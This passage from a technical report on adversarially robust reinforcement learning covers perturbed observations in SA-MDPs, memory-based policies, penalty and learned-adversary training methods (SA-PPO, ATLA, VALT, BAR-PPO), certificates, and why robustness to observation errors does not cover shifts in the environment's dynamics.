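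The bound also covers only the loss relative to the policy's own value without attack. "Always stay" has a distance of 0 and loses nothing, but it earns nothing from state 1 even without an attack. In the three-state example, acting alike everywhere is a compromise, because state 1 requires a different action from the other two. Acting alike is more promising where neighbouring states require similar actions, as they often do when controlling a robot's joints. Zhang and colleagues use the bound to justify penalising differences in action probabilities during training.

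### Choosing a policy for known starting states

Han and colleagues avoid the conflict between states by changing what counts as the best policy. They weight each state by the probability that the agent starts there and maximise the average value under the worst adversary:

$$\max_\pi\sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,\tilde V_\pi(s_0).$$

They prove that some policy always reaches this maximum when the numbers of states and actions are finite. With only one agent, their model is an SA-MDP, so the result also applies to SA-MDPs. Their definition can also rank some policies that the older one can't. In their two-agent game, one policy is worth 0 from state 1 and 100 from state 2, while a random policy is worth 50 from both. If the game always starts in state 2, the first policy is better.

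In the three-state example, the adversary can show the same state at every step, which forces a memoryless agent to use the same action probabilities everywhere. Under the same objective, no memoryless policy can therefore do better than the best policy that ignores its observations, which is easy to find.

If the three starting states are equally likely, "always stay" is best, with an average value of 66.7. The coin-tossing policy averages 50 and "always move" averages 33.3. If the agent always starts in state 1, the best memoryless policy moves with probability about 0.1 at every step, whatever the agent observes, and has a value of 60.7. The agent has to leave state 1 at some point but cannot tell when it has left, and a low probability of moving lets it collect many rewards in states 2 and 3 before it moves on.

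The designer now needs to know where the agent will start, and a policy that is best on average can still do very badly from an unlikely starting state. "Always stay" averages 66.7 even though a third of its runs earn nothing.

For teams of agents, Han and colleagues also considered a different standard, a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. They found that no equilibrium may hold from every state, for much the same reason. Choices that are stable in one state can conflict with those stable in another, and agents with false observations cannot tell which state they are in.

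### What memory adds

If an agent has a memory and always starts in state 1 of the three-state example, it can earn the full 100 instead of 60.7 by moving once and then staying forever. It needs no observations, because it knows where it started and what its action did.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that policies with memory might restore a single policy that is best from every state, but did not analyse them. In *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) return to the three-state example and prove that memory does not restore one. For each starting state there is a policy worth 100, so a policy that was best from every state would have to earn 1 on its first step from each of them. This requires moving with certainty from state 1 and staying with certainty in state 2. If the adversary shows the same state in both cases, the agent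 must choose its first action with the same probabilities in both, so it cannot meet both requirements.

If the distribution of starting states is fixed, however, Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that a best policy with memory exists. They also show that the policies that do best against the worst adversary are exactly those in a Nash equilibrium between agent and adversary. The benefit of memory depends on the starting distribution. If the three states are equally likely at the start, an adversary that always shows the same state leaves them equally likely after every action. The agent can then earn at most $2/3$ per step on average, so memory cannot improve on the 66.7 from "always stay".

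In most environments, memory is useful because it lets the agent compare successive observations. Sun and Zheng do this by tracking the set $M_t$ of possible true states at time $t$. After each action, the agent works out which states it could have reached from $M_t$. It then discards those that could not have produced the next observation. This resembles the belief update in a POMDP, but the states have no probabilities because the agent does not know how the adversary chooses among the permitted observations.

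Suppose an agent moves along a line of numbered squares, one square to the right per step, and each observation can be wrong by at most one square. It observes 5, so it is on square 4, 5 or 6. After a move it must be on 5, 6 or 7. If it observes 5 again, only 5 and 6 remain possible. After another move it must be on 6 or 7, and if it then observes 8, it knows it is on 7. The three observations together identify the true state, although each alone allows three squares.

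An adversary can prevent this by keeping its errors consistent. If it reports 5, 6 and 7 in turn, each new observation allows the same three squares as the agent's prediction, so the agent learns nothing. In that case, Sun and Zheng have the agent act pessimistically by picking the action whose lowest value across the remaining possible states is highest. They leave open how an attacker might exploit or manipulate the agent's set of possible states.

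To study such responses, Kaplowitz and colleagues let both the agent and the adversary remember the past. They translate the SA-MDP into a game in which only one player sees the true state, a type of game that already had a solver. The solver requires both players to move at the same time, so Kaplowitz and colleagues split each step into two halves, with only the adversary having a real choice in the first and only the agent in the second. They discount each half-step by $\sqrt\gamma$ and rescale the rewards to keep the total return unchanged. The solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game and tightens them until the gap is small enough.

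They tried this on a 12-step version of Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With the standard starting position, a fixed sequence of actions was optimal whatever the screen showed, so the adversary had no effect. They therefore started the game at random from one of two positions that the adversary could make the agent confuse. Without an adversary, the value was 0.857. Under attack, it was about 0.759 when neither side had memory and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered about 60% of the loss.

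In a two-step game that Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed by hand, the value instead fell from 0.25 to 0 when both sides gained memory. They conclude that memory can change the outcome in either direction. This does not show that an agent is safer without memory, because the reward that it can guarantee itself cannot fall when both sides gain memory. The agent can still play a memoryless policy, and memory does not help the adversary against such a policy, because the adversary's problem is then an ordinary MDP. The value was presumably 0.25 only because the memoryless adversary could not adapt its false reports to the agent's first action.

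Exact solutions with memory are feasible only for short games, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. On randomly generated games, the solver of Kaplowitz and colleagues averaged 1.5 seconds for six steps and 52 seconds for eight. A ten-step game with 3.1 million states took about 2,200 seconds. Approximate solvers could handle longer games, but without the same guarantee that the result is close to an equilibrium.

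## Training methods that resist perturbed observations

An SA-MDP can be solved exactly only if it is very small, so an agent that controls a simulated robot or plays a video game needs an approximate defence. One family of methods penalises the agent during training when a small change in its observation changes its action. Another trains the agent against an adversary that learns alongside it. Some methods work out the true state from the history of observations, and others prove limits on the effect of any allowed perturbation.

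### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues turn the total variation distance in the previous section's smoothness bound into a penalty, which they add to the objectives of three standard training algorithms.

In PPO for continuous control, a network outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$, and the agent draws its action from a normal distribution around that mean with covariance $\Sigma$. Total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so the penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead. The total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. The resulting method, SA-PPO, adds the penalty

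$$\tfrac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr).$$

Suppose the mean of a single motor command is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and some false state in $B(s)$ moves the mean to 0.5. The KL divergence is $\tfrac12(0.3/0.5)^2=0.18$, so the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{0.18/2}=0.3$ (the exact value is 0.24). The penalty sums over the states the agent visits in training, but the bound takes a maximum over all states, so a low penalty does not establish how the agent behaves in states it rarely visits.

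To compute the penalty, the algorithm has to find the worst $\hat s$ for each visited state. Ordinary gradient ascent cannot move away from $s$, because the difference in actions and its gradient are both zero at $\hat s=s$. Zhang and colleagues instead use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) or convex relaxation. SGLD adds random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search away from $s$, and projects the result back into $B(s)$. Ten steps were enough in their experiments. SGLD may miss the worst false state, so it can underestimate the penalty. Convex relaxation replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with simpler upper and lower bounds, and uses them to compute an upper bound on the penalty over $B(s)$. Training then reduces this bound, which takes a few times the computation of an ordinary pass through the network.

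DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) outputs one action $\pi(s)$ with no randomness, so the total variation distance between any two different actions is 1. SA-DDPG gets around this by imagining normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each action. The distance is then roughly proportional to the gap between the actions, and the penalty becomes

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac1\sigma\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2.$$

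(The $\pi$ under the root is the number 3.14. The constant is twice what the definition of total variation distance used here would give, but this makes no difference in practice, because the designer multiplies the penalty by an adjustable weight.)

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each available action and takes the highest. Here the penalty only has to keep the best action $a^*$ in the true state on top:

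$$\sum_s\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\,-c\Bigr\}.$$

Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest value in the true state. If a false state gives $a^*$ a value of 4.7 and another action 4.9, SA-DQN's penalty for that state is 0.2. Training lowers the penalty until $a^*$ leads every other action by a small margin $c$ under every allowed observation. A larger lead does not lower the penalty further.

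All three methods assume that the designer knows the size of the errors, but not how often they occur or whether one error resembles the next. They also assume that neighbouring states call for similar actions.

### The 2020 results

Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has a full body and a state with 376 coordinates. The adversary could change each normalised coordinate by at most $\epsilon$, which was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the others. The five attacks on each agent included random noise and a method that learns the value of each action to the agent, then searches for the observation that makes the agent take the worst one. The table gives the average natural reward over 50 episodes, followed by the average under the most damaging attack.

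| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,168 → 733 | 4,620 → 914 | 5,271 → 884 |
| PPO with attacks in half of the training steps | 174 → 42 | −11 → −12 | 234 → 98 |
| PPO with attacks in all training steps | 6 → 4 | −113 → −115 | 141 → 113 |
| SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

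Under attack, SA-PPO kept 92% of its reward in Humanoid but only 40% in Hopper. Without an attack, it earned more than plain PPO in Humanoid. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs, so at least 15 agents were trained with each method. The median SA-PPO agent did better under attack than the median PPO agent.

Naive adversarial training, which attacks the agent while it learns, did worse than no defence in all three tasks. However, the attack used in training was poor. PPO learns the value of states but not of actions, so the attack searched for the false state with the lowest estimated value, but seeing that state does not necessarily make the agent act badly. The result is therefore evidence only against this form of adversarial training.

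The penalty also worked with the other two algorithms, DDPG and DQN. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the attack cut plain DDPG's score from 1,487 to 142, but SA-DDPG's only from 2,186 to 2,007. In the Atari game Pong, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range took plain DQN from the highest possible score, 21, to the lowest, −21, while SA-DQN still scored 21. In Freeway, the defence lowered the score without an attack from 34 to 30, but SA-DQN still scored 30 under attack, while plain DQN scored 0.

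### Training against a learned adversary

The penalty depends on how much an action changes, not on how much harm the change does. Yet some policies are fragile because of the route they take. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues illustrate this with a valley that has a short, narrow bridge and a longer, wide one. In clear weather the narrow bridge is better, but in fog the agent should take the wide one, however smoothly its actions vary with its observations. (Their paper, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, proposes one of the methods described below.)

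Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed the same weakness in a grid world, using an agent with no neural network. The agent had an exact optimal policy for reaching a target among traps. An adversary that could shift the observed position by only one square repeatedly made the agent walk into a trap.

As the previous section explained, finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP, so a second agent can learn to be the adversary. Its network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm projects back into $B(s)$. This adversary can account for later consequences and doesn't need access to the agent's network. In Ant, the strongest earlier attack made the robot stand still and earn less than a tenth of its normal reward, while the learned adversary made it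 walk backwards and earn a large negative reward.

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) uses such an adversary in training:

1. Hold the agent's policy fixed and train the adversary against it.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent on the observations that the adversary produces.
3. Return to step 1, so that the adversary adapts to the new policy.

In step 2 the observations follow a fixed rule, so the agent faces a POMDP. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave it a recurrent network and found that this could make it more robust than an agent whose network has no memory.

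ATLA assumes the same perturbation set as the penalty methods. It also assumes that the agent won't meet an adversary much stronger than the one in training. Training the adversary roughly doubles the number of steps in the environment. WocaR, a later method, avoids these extra steps by estimating the agent's worst-case value directly, without a trained adversary. PA-ATLA keeps the adversary but simplifies its task in large state spaces. The adversary learns only which way to push the agent's action, and a separate calculation finds the perturbation that does so.

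Nakanishi and colleagues wanted to use learned adversaries with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs far less experience than PPO because it stores and reuses old experience. Alternating training works poorly with SAC because the adversary has to learn from the current agent's behaviour, but the stored experience comes from many earlier versions of the agent. Their solution, virtual alternative training (VALT), uses the fact that whatever the agent gains, the adversary loses. The adversary's value function is therefore the agent's with the sign reversed, so the algorithm can choose perturbations from the agent's own value estimates without training the adversary separately.

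VALT also softens the worst case. One version, VALT-SOFT, shows the false state $\hat s$ with probability

$$\nu(\hat s|s)\propto p(\hat s|s)\,e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\tau},$$

where $p$ is a uniform distribution over the allowed false states and $V(s,\hat s)$ is the value of acting on $\hat s$ when the true state is $s$. If one false state leaves the agent a value of 8 and another leaves it 10, the adversary picks the worse one with probability 0.88 at $\tau=1$ and 0.55 at $\tau=10$. As $\tau$ approaches 0, it always picks the worse one. The other version, VALT-EPS, shows the worst false state it can find with a fixed probability and a random one otherwise.

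The next table gives the natural reward and the lowest average reward across all attacks tested, including several learned adversaries. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot. "Penalty" means SA-PPO's penalty on changes of action.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,018 → 871 | 3,895 → 540 | 5,917 → −128 | 5,628 → −404 |
| PPO with penalty | 3,617 → 1,528 | 4,323 → 281 | 5,613 → 2,839 | 5,543 → 3,196 |
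| ATLA | 3,484 → 1,806 | 3,948 → 2,359 | 5,082 → 3,504 | 5,433 → 2,408 |
| WocaR | 3,689 → 1,575 | 4,579 → 3,791 | 4,388 → 1,566 | 5,501 → −637 |
| Plain SAC | 3,199 → 2,979 | 5,866 → 337 | 10,985 → −51 | 6,583 → −1,953 |
| SAC with penalty | 3,237 → 2,947 | 5,840 → 5,180 | 6,350 → 2,026 | 6,790 → 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 3,297 → 3,212 | 5,901 → 3,442 | 6,027 → 4,647 | 6,332 → 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,228 → 2,986 | 5,604 → 4,981 | 5,881 → 3,584 | 6,719 → 2,757 |

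No method is best on every task. VALT-EPS leads in Hopper and HalfCheetah, SAC with the penalty leads in Walker2d, and PPO with the penalty leads in Ant. In Hopper, SAC with no defence kept more reward than any defended version of PPO, so the choice of training algorithm mattered more there than the choice of defence. Rewards also varied widely. In Walker2d, VALT-EPS averaged 3,442 under its worst attack with a standard deviation of 2,428, so some runs went well and others failed.

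In Walker2d, PPO with the penalty still earned a reward of 4,097 under the strongest type of attack from 2020, but learned adversaries reduced that to 281. The rewards agents earned under the 2020 attacks are therefore upper limits on what they would earn against a better attacker.

### Inferring the true state from history

An agent that can work out which state it is in doesn't have to act the same way throughout $B(s)$. In the grid world with traps, Zhang and colleagues fixed the adversary and gave the resulting POMDP to a standard solver, which found a robust policy that uses the agent's history.

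The solver could do this because it knew the adversary's rule. Sun and Zheng's method doesn't need that knowledge and instead tracks the set of possible true states. Suppose the agent's history leaves two possibilities, a wall on its left or a wall on its right. Steering away from the wall is worth 10, steering into it is worth −20, and braking is worth 3 either way. The pessimistic agent brakes, because braking has the best worst case. If one more observation rules out the wall on the left, the agent steers left and earns 10. Even with this extra observation, a smooth policy would have to act almost identically whether the wall was on the left or the right.

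Listing the possible states is impractical when the observation is an image, so Sun and Zheng also use a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to clean the observation before the agent acts on it. The model learns to remove, step by step, noise that researchers have added to clean images. To clean a perturbed image, one can add enough random noise to mask the adversary's pattern and then use the model to reconstruct a plausible image.

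Reconstruction helps most when the perturbed image is unlike any the environment would produce, such as one with a faint pattern across the whole screen. If the adversary shows an ordinary image of a different state, a denoiser has nothing to correct, and the agent can detect the error only from its history of observations and actions.

These methods make weaker assumptions about how much the agent's action may change, but stronger ones about the environment. Tracking the possible states requires a transition model that remains accurate in deployment, and a denoiser requires clean examples of what the agent will encounter. The denoiser may mistake a real but unfamiliar state for noise and replace it with a familiar one.

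### Certified actions and certified reward

An agent's reward under attack measures its performance only against the attacks tried, whereas a certificate is a proof that holds for every perturbation in $B(s)$.

Passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers is the least compute-intensive way to bound its output. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1 and two hidden units, $\max(0,1+x)$ and $\max(0,1-x)$, whose sum is the output. Each unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the interval method places the output between 1.8 and 2.2. The true output is always 2, because one unit falls by as much as the other rises. The interval is valid but too wide, and in a deep network the excess builds up from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues use a tighter relaxation that tracks how the units depend on the input.

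SA-DQN was evaluated by the proportion of its actions during play that were certified, meaning that provably no attack within the allowed size could change them. With convex relaxation in training, this was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. Plain DQN had no certified actions, and neither did the version of SA-DQN that searches for bad perturbations by gradient steps, even though that version also scored 21 in Pong under attack. An agent can therefore resist every attack it is tested against even when no one can prove that it would resist the others.

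Certificates for individual actions also guarantee the reward when they cover every action in a run, as in Pong, because an adversary then cannot change the run. When they cover 98.4% of actions, a run of 1,000 actions contains about 16 that an adversary might change, and a single change can lead to states where nobody has checked the agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that certifying reward was impossible for most tasks.

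Randomised smoothing provides another kind of guarantee. The agent deliberately adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each coordinate of its observation before acting. If an adversary moves the observation by a distance of at most $r$, the noisy observations before and after the attack have a total variation distance of at most

$$\delta=2\Phi\Bigl(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\Bigr)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The agent's action probabilities can differ by no more than this, whatever network it uses. With this $\delta$, the sharper of the two limits in the previous section becomes a guarantee on the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, noise 100 times as large as the perturbation gives $\delta\approx0.004$ and a maximum loss of about 29 out of 100. With noise only ten times as large, the guaranteed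 maximum loss is about 81.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) adds noise to the agent's observations and proves a guarantee on total reward against an adversary with a limited total amount of perturbation over an episode. This limit suits occasional attacks better than a sensor that is always slightly wrong. The guarantee is relative to the reward the agent earns with the added noise, which may be low if the noise obscures most of what it observes. Like every certificate, this one no longer holds once an error exceeds the size it assumes.

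### Natural reward and attack reward

Robust agents sometimes earn less natural reward (reward without an attack) than plain SAC, but not always. In HalfCheetah, plain SAC earned 10,985 without an attack, while VALT-EPS, the most robust agent in the table, earned 6,027. In Walker2d, SAC with the penalty matched plain SAC without an attack and earned about 15 times as much when both were attacked.

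Sometimes no policy can be optimal both with and without an attack. This happens in the three-state example of the previous section because the adversary can make the agent confuse states that require different actions. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases by assuming that the adversary can show only false states in which the best action is the same as in the true state. An ordinary optimal policy then takes the right action whatever the adversary shows, so it is also optimal under attack.

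If the two goals share the same best policy, any trade-off must come from training. Li and colleagues compare ordinary policy optimisation with a version that maximises the agent's value under its strongest adversary. They prove that after $K$ training steps of the adversarial version, the average squared gradient $g_k$ of that value satisfies

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb E\,\|g_k\|^2\le\frac{c_1}{\sqrt K}+c_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{adv}},$$

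where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ measures how far the adversary in training is from the strongest one, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Four times as many steps halve the first term, but more training does not reduce the second. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy no longer help, not that the policy is the best one. Ordinary policy optimisation has the same limitation and converges at the same rate, so the theorem alone does not explain why adversarial training gives lower natural reward.

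Their explanation is that the strongest adversary creates additional places for training to get stuck. A small example, constructed for this report, shows how. In state 1, action B ends the run with a reward of 4, while action A leads to state 2. In state 2, A ends the run with a reward of 10 and B ends it with a reward of 0. Runs start in state 1 with probability 0.8 and in state 2 otherwise, and rewards are not discounted. A is the best action in both states, so always choosing A earns 10 with or without an adversary that can swap the two observations.

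Suppose training starts from a policy that always chooses B, which earns $0.8\cdot4=3.2$ on average. Without an adversary, the agent soon learns that A is better in state 2. State 2 then becomes worth reaching, so the agent learns to choose A in state 1 as well.

With the strongest adversary, this route is closed. If the agent becomes more likely to choose A after one observation only, the adversary shows the other observation in state 2, and the agent gains nothing there. If the agent chooses A with a small probability $q$ after both observations, its value is

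$$0.2\cdot10q+0.8\,[4(1-q)+10q^2]=3.2-1.2q+8q^2,$$

which is below 3.2 until $q$ exceeds 0.15. Training by small steps therefore stays at "always B". The adversary can't reduce the value of this policy at all, but the policy earns less than a third of what is possible.

Li and colleagues prove that such cases exist and give a two-state example in which about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution. It is harder to establish whether the same mechanism causes the losses in large tasks, but their measurements on MuJoCo are at least consistent with it. The table gives natural reward and the lowest average reward across six attacks, for the median of 17 trained agents.

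| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 3,081 → 79 | 4,662 → 336 | 5,048 → −213 | 5,381 → −3,107 |
| PPO against its strongest adversary | 2,101 → 1,001 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 1,709 → 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 → 1,286 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,367 → 2,355 |
| BAR-PPO | 3,684 → 1,340 | 4,732 → 2,699 | 4,837 → 3,181 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

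Training against the strongest adversary reduced natural reward by 32% to 72%. In Ant, the resulting agent lost only about 4% of its reward under attack, but SA-PPO earned more both with and without the attack. The proportion of reward that an agent keeps under attack is therefore a poor measure of a defence when the agent's natural reward is low.

Li and colleagues propose BAR-PPO. Its adversary shows the agent the false state that most changes its action probabilities, measured by the KL divergence, whether or not the change reduces the reward. SA-PPO penalises nearly the same quantity, but BAR-PPO uses it only to choose which observations the agent trains on. The objective also includes some ordinary training on true observations.

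In the example with actions A and B, such an adversary swaps the two observations as soon as the agent treats them differently, and keeps them swapped. The agent can then learn that A is better after whichever observation appears in state 2. From there it improves as it would without an adversary, until it always chooses A.

Combining ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary did not match BAR-PPO's results. In HalfCheetah and Ant, BAR-PPO's natural reward was 3% and 7% lower than this simpler mixture's, but its worst reward under attack was 193% and 138% higher. In Hopper, BAR-PPO's advantage over SA-PPO (1,340 against 1,286) is too small to mean much given the spread between episodes.

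The two tables cannot be used to rank BAR-PPO against VALT. With the same $\epsilon$, WocaR scored 1,064 under attack in Walker2d in the tests of Li and colleagues and 3,791 in those of Nakanishi and colleagues, so the details of training and attack make a large difference. Neither group tested Humanoid. The assumption behind the theory of Li and colleagues can hold only approximately for these robots, because the best motor command usually changes slightly with the state.

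### Attacks that leave the task solvable

BAR-PPO changes how the adversary chooses an observation but keeps the allowed size of the perturbation fixed. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the size to the situation. A robot in an open field can cope with large errors, but on a narrow bridge the same errors may make the task impossible, leaving the agent nothing to learn from.

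They allow only attacks that preserve at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the best achievable value without an attack and the best achievable value under the worst attack. If these values are 100 and 20 and $\alpha=0.6$, an agent that adapts to the attack must still be able to achieve at least $20+0.6\cdot80=68$. Setting $\alpha=1$ rules out any attack that lowers the best achievable value, while $\alpha=0$ allows every attack.

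$\alpha$ also affects how cautious the agent becomes. Suppose a short route is worth 10 normally and 2 under the worst attack, while a detour is worth 8 and 6. If the attack leaves exactly the required fraction, then at $\alpha=0.6$ the short route is worth 6.8 and the detour 7.2, so the agent learns to take the detour. At $\alpha=0.7$ the values are 7.6 and 7.4, so it learns to take the short route.

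In a large task nobody knows the best achievable values, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with a slowly updated copy of the agent's policy. A network predicts the return this copy would get from the current state under each size of perturbation. The algorithm finds the largest size that preserves the required fraction and usually attacks with a smaller one. It occasionally exceeds that limit so that the network also learns how strong attacks affect the return.

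They tested this on HalfCheetah with an already trained SAC agent and three training runs per setting. Agents trained with one fixed size of perturbation did well at that size but poorly at very different ones. Drawing the size at random protected agents over a wider range. The adaptive method with $\alpha=0.6$ got more reward under attack than either at every size tested, and also kept a higher natural reward. The evidence comes from one robot, and the attacks in the main comparison followed the gradient of the agent's value estimates. Learned adversaries, which did so much damage to PPO with the penalty in Walker2d, would be a harder test.

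## Why protection against observation errors does not cover a shift in the true state

The training methods in the previous section all leave the environment as it was. An attack on the observations can make a simulated robot walk backwards, but the floor keeps its friction and the joints respond to each motor command as before. For this reason Ding and colleagues conclude that protection against observation errors does not extend to real state shifts, but they say so only in two short passages of an appendix, without a proof. (The theorem in their paper compares their own model with robust MDPs.) Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

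1. In a POMDP or an SA-MDP, the disturbance acts before the agent chooses its action, by changing the observation.
2. The environment then draws the next state from the nominal kernel at the true state.
3. The agent therefore only experiences transitions that the nominal kernel can produce.
4. A real state shift brings other transitions, for which the agent is unprepared.

The definition of an SA-MDP specifies where the disturbance acts and which kernel produces the next state, and a short calculation from it shows that the agent experiences only nominal transitions. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit of their model and consider robust MDPs more suitable for changes in the environment's physical parameters, such as mass or length. The conclusion that the agent is unprepared for other transitions is easier to dispute, because an agent may act well in a state it was not prepared for.

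### How far a false observation can change the next state

Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, and let $\nu(\tilde s|s,h)$ be the probability that the agent receives observation $\tilde s$ when the true state is $s$. In a POMDP, $\nu$ is the observation function $O$. In an SA-MDP, it puts all its probability on one state in $B(s)$. It can also describe a gauge that sticks or an attacker with a memory. The agent, which may have a memory too, chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|\tilde s,h)$. The environment responds only to $s$ and $a$, so

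$$\Pr(s'|s,h)=\sum_{\tilde s}\nu(\tilde s|s,h)\sum_a\pi(a|\tilde s,h)\,p(s'|s,a)=\sum_a w(a)\,p(s'|s,a),$$

$$w(a)=\sum_{\tilde s}\nu(\tilde s|s,h)\,\pi(a|\tilde s,h).$$

Observation errors change only the weights $w(a)$, which are never negative and sum to 1. The distribution of the next state is therefore still a mixture, or weighted average, of the distributions that the individual actions produce in the nominal environment.

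If no action leads from $s$ to $s'$, every term in the mixture is zero. The same holds at every step, so observation errors can never bring the environment to a state that no sequence of actions could have reached. They also cannot make a next state more likely than the most favourable action makes it, or less likely than the least favourable action does.

When the can-collecting robot's battery is high, searching leaves it low with probability 0.2, while waiting or recharging leaves it high. False gauge readings can therefore produce any probability from 0 to 0.2 of a low battery at the next step. With the aged battery, searching leaves it low with probability 0.6. A robot could train against every possible gauge error and never experience a battery that drains this fast.

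Some changes to the transition kernel have the same effect as observation errors. Suppose the floor becomes slippery, and a robot that tries to step forward stays where it is 30% of the time. If standing still is one of its actions, false observations that make it stand still instead of stepping forward 30% of the time have the same effect on its next state. A guarantee against observation errors then also covers the slippery floor, if the reward depends only on the states and the allowed false observations can make the robot stand still that often.

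A smooth policy may not meet that last condition. If the robot steps forward after every observation in $B(s)$, no attack can make it stand still, so the guarantee does not cover a floor that holds it in place. Smoothing a policy reduces the reward it loses to false observations but also narrows the range of transitions the guarantee covers.

### A policy that no false observation can harm

The four-state environment that Ding and colleagues construct for their theorem also shows how a policy can resist every observation error and still fail. The states are $[0,0]$, $[0,1]$, $[1,0]$ and $[1,1]$. A run starts in $[0,0]$ and, in this version, lasts 11 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1 if the two digits of the current state are equal and 0 otherwise.

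Only the first action matters. The agent chooses $a=0$ or $a=1$, a hidden variable $c$ is also 0 or 1, and the next state is $[c,a]$. The state then stays the same until the end of the run. (One formula in their proof gives a different next state for action 1 when $c=1$, but their calculation of the values uses $[1,1]$, as here.)

In training, $c$ is always 0. Action 0 keeps the environment in $[0,0]$ and earns 11, while action 1 leads to $[0,1]$ and earns only the 1 from the first step. More generally, if the agent chooses action 0 with probability $q$ and $c$ is 1 with probability $\rho$, the expected total is

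$$1+10\,[q(1-\rho)+(1-q)\rho].$$

The following table compares four policies. In the third column, the adversary may show the agent any of the four states, while $c$ remains 0. In the last column, the observations are correct, but $c$ has changed to 1.

| Policy | As in training | Worst false observations | Hidden variable changes to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 after observing $[0,0]$, otherwise action 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
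| Always action 0 | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

A designer who solves the SA-MDP replaces the first policy with "always action 0" and raises the reward under attack from 1 to 11. The value under attack is 1 plus 10 times the lowest probability of action 0 across the allowed observations, so the best policy must choose action 0 in the first step after every allowed observation. This policy ignores its observation, so the smoothness bound gives a loss of 0 and every action can be certified.

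When $c$ changes to 1, the same policy earns a total of 1, the lowest any policy can earn, because every run begins with one step in $[0,0]$. While $c$ is 0, observation errors can only send the environment to $[0,0]$ or $[0,1]$, so training against them would never have included $[1,0]$, where the agent now ends up.

Solving the environment as a POMDP gives the same result. Action 0 is best at every belief, because in the other three states the action makes no difference. After taking it, the agent predicts $[0,0]$ with certainty. If its model assumes a perfect sensor, a reading of $[1,0]$ has probability 0, and Bayes' rule divides by zero. If its model allows for sensor errors, the agent treats the correct reading as noise. Even ten correct readings in a row leave its belief in $[0,0]$ at 1, because Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a state whose prior probability is 0.

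Sun and Zheng's method tracks the set of possible true states, which would become empty unless $[1,0]$ were an allowed false reading for $[0,0]$. An agent can tell from an empty set or an undefined belief that its model is wrong, but here it can do so only after it has taken the only action that matters.

### Making the hidden variable part of a POMDP's state

One could object that this comparison is unfair because a POMDP's state can include variables the agent never observes directly, such as $c$. If the state includes $c$, the model contains the transitions for both of its values, and the agent plans for the "shift" as one of the possible cases.

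The objection is correct, but the result depends on the prior probability of $c=1$. If it is 0.5, every policy has an expected total of 6, so "always action 0" is as good as any other on this measure, although it earns 11 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. If the prior is 0.1, action 0 has an expected total of $0.9\cdot11+0.1\cdot1=10$, against 2 for action 1. The agent therefore chooses action 0 and still earns only 1 if the shift occurs. This choice takes the shift into account, and the risk is reasonable if 0.1 is the right probability.

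A POMDP is more useful if the agent can learn about $c$ before it acts. Suppose each reading of $c$ is right 85% of the time. Two readings of 1 would raise the agent's belief in $c=1$ from 0.1 to 0.78, and it would switch to action 1. But the agent can recognise the shift only because the designer included $c$ in the model, with transitions for each of its values and a prior above zero. A POMDP that models only sensor noise does not protect the agent against this shift.

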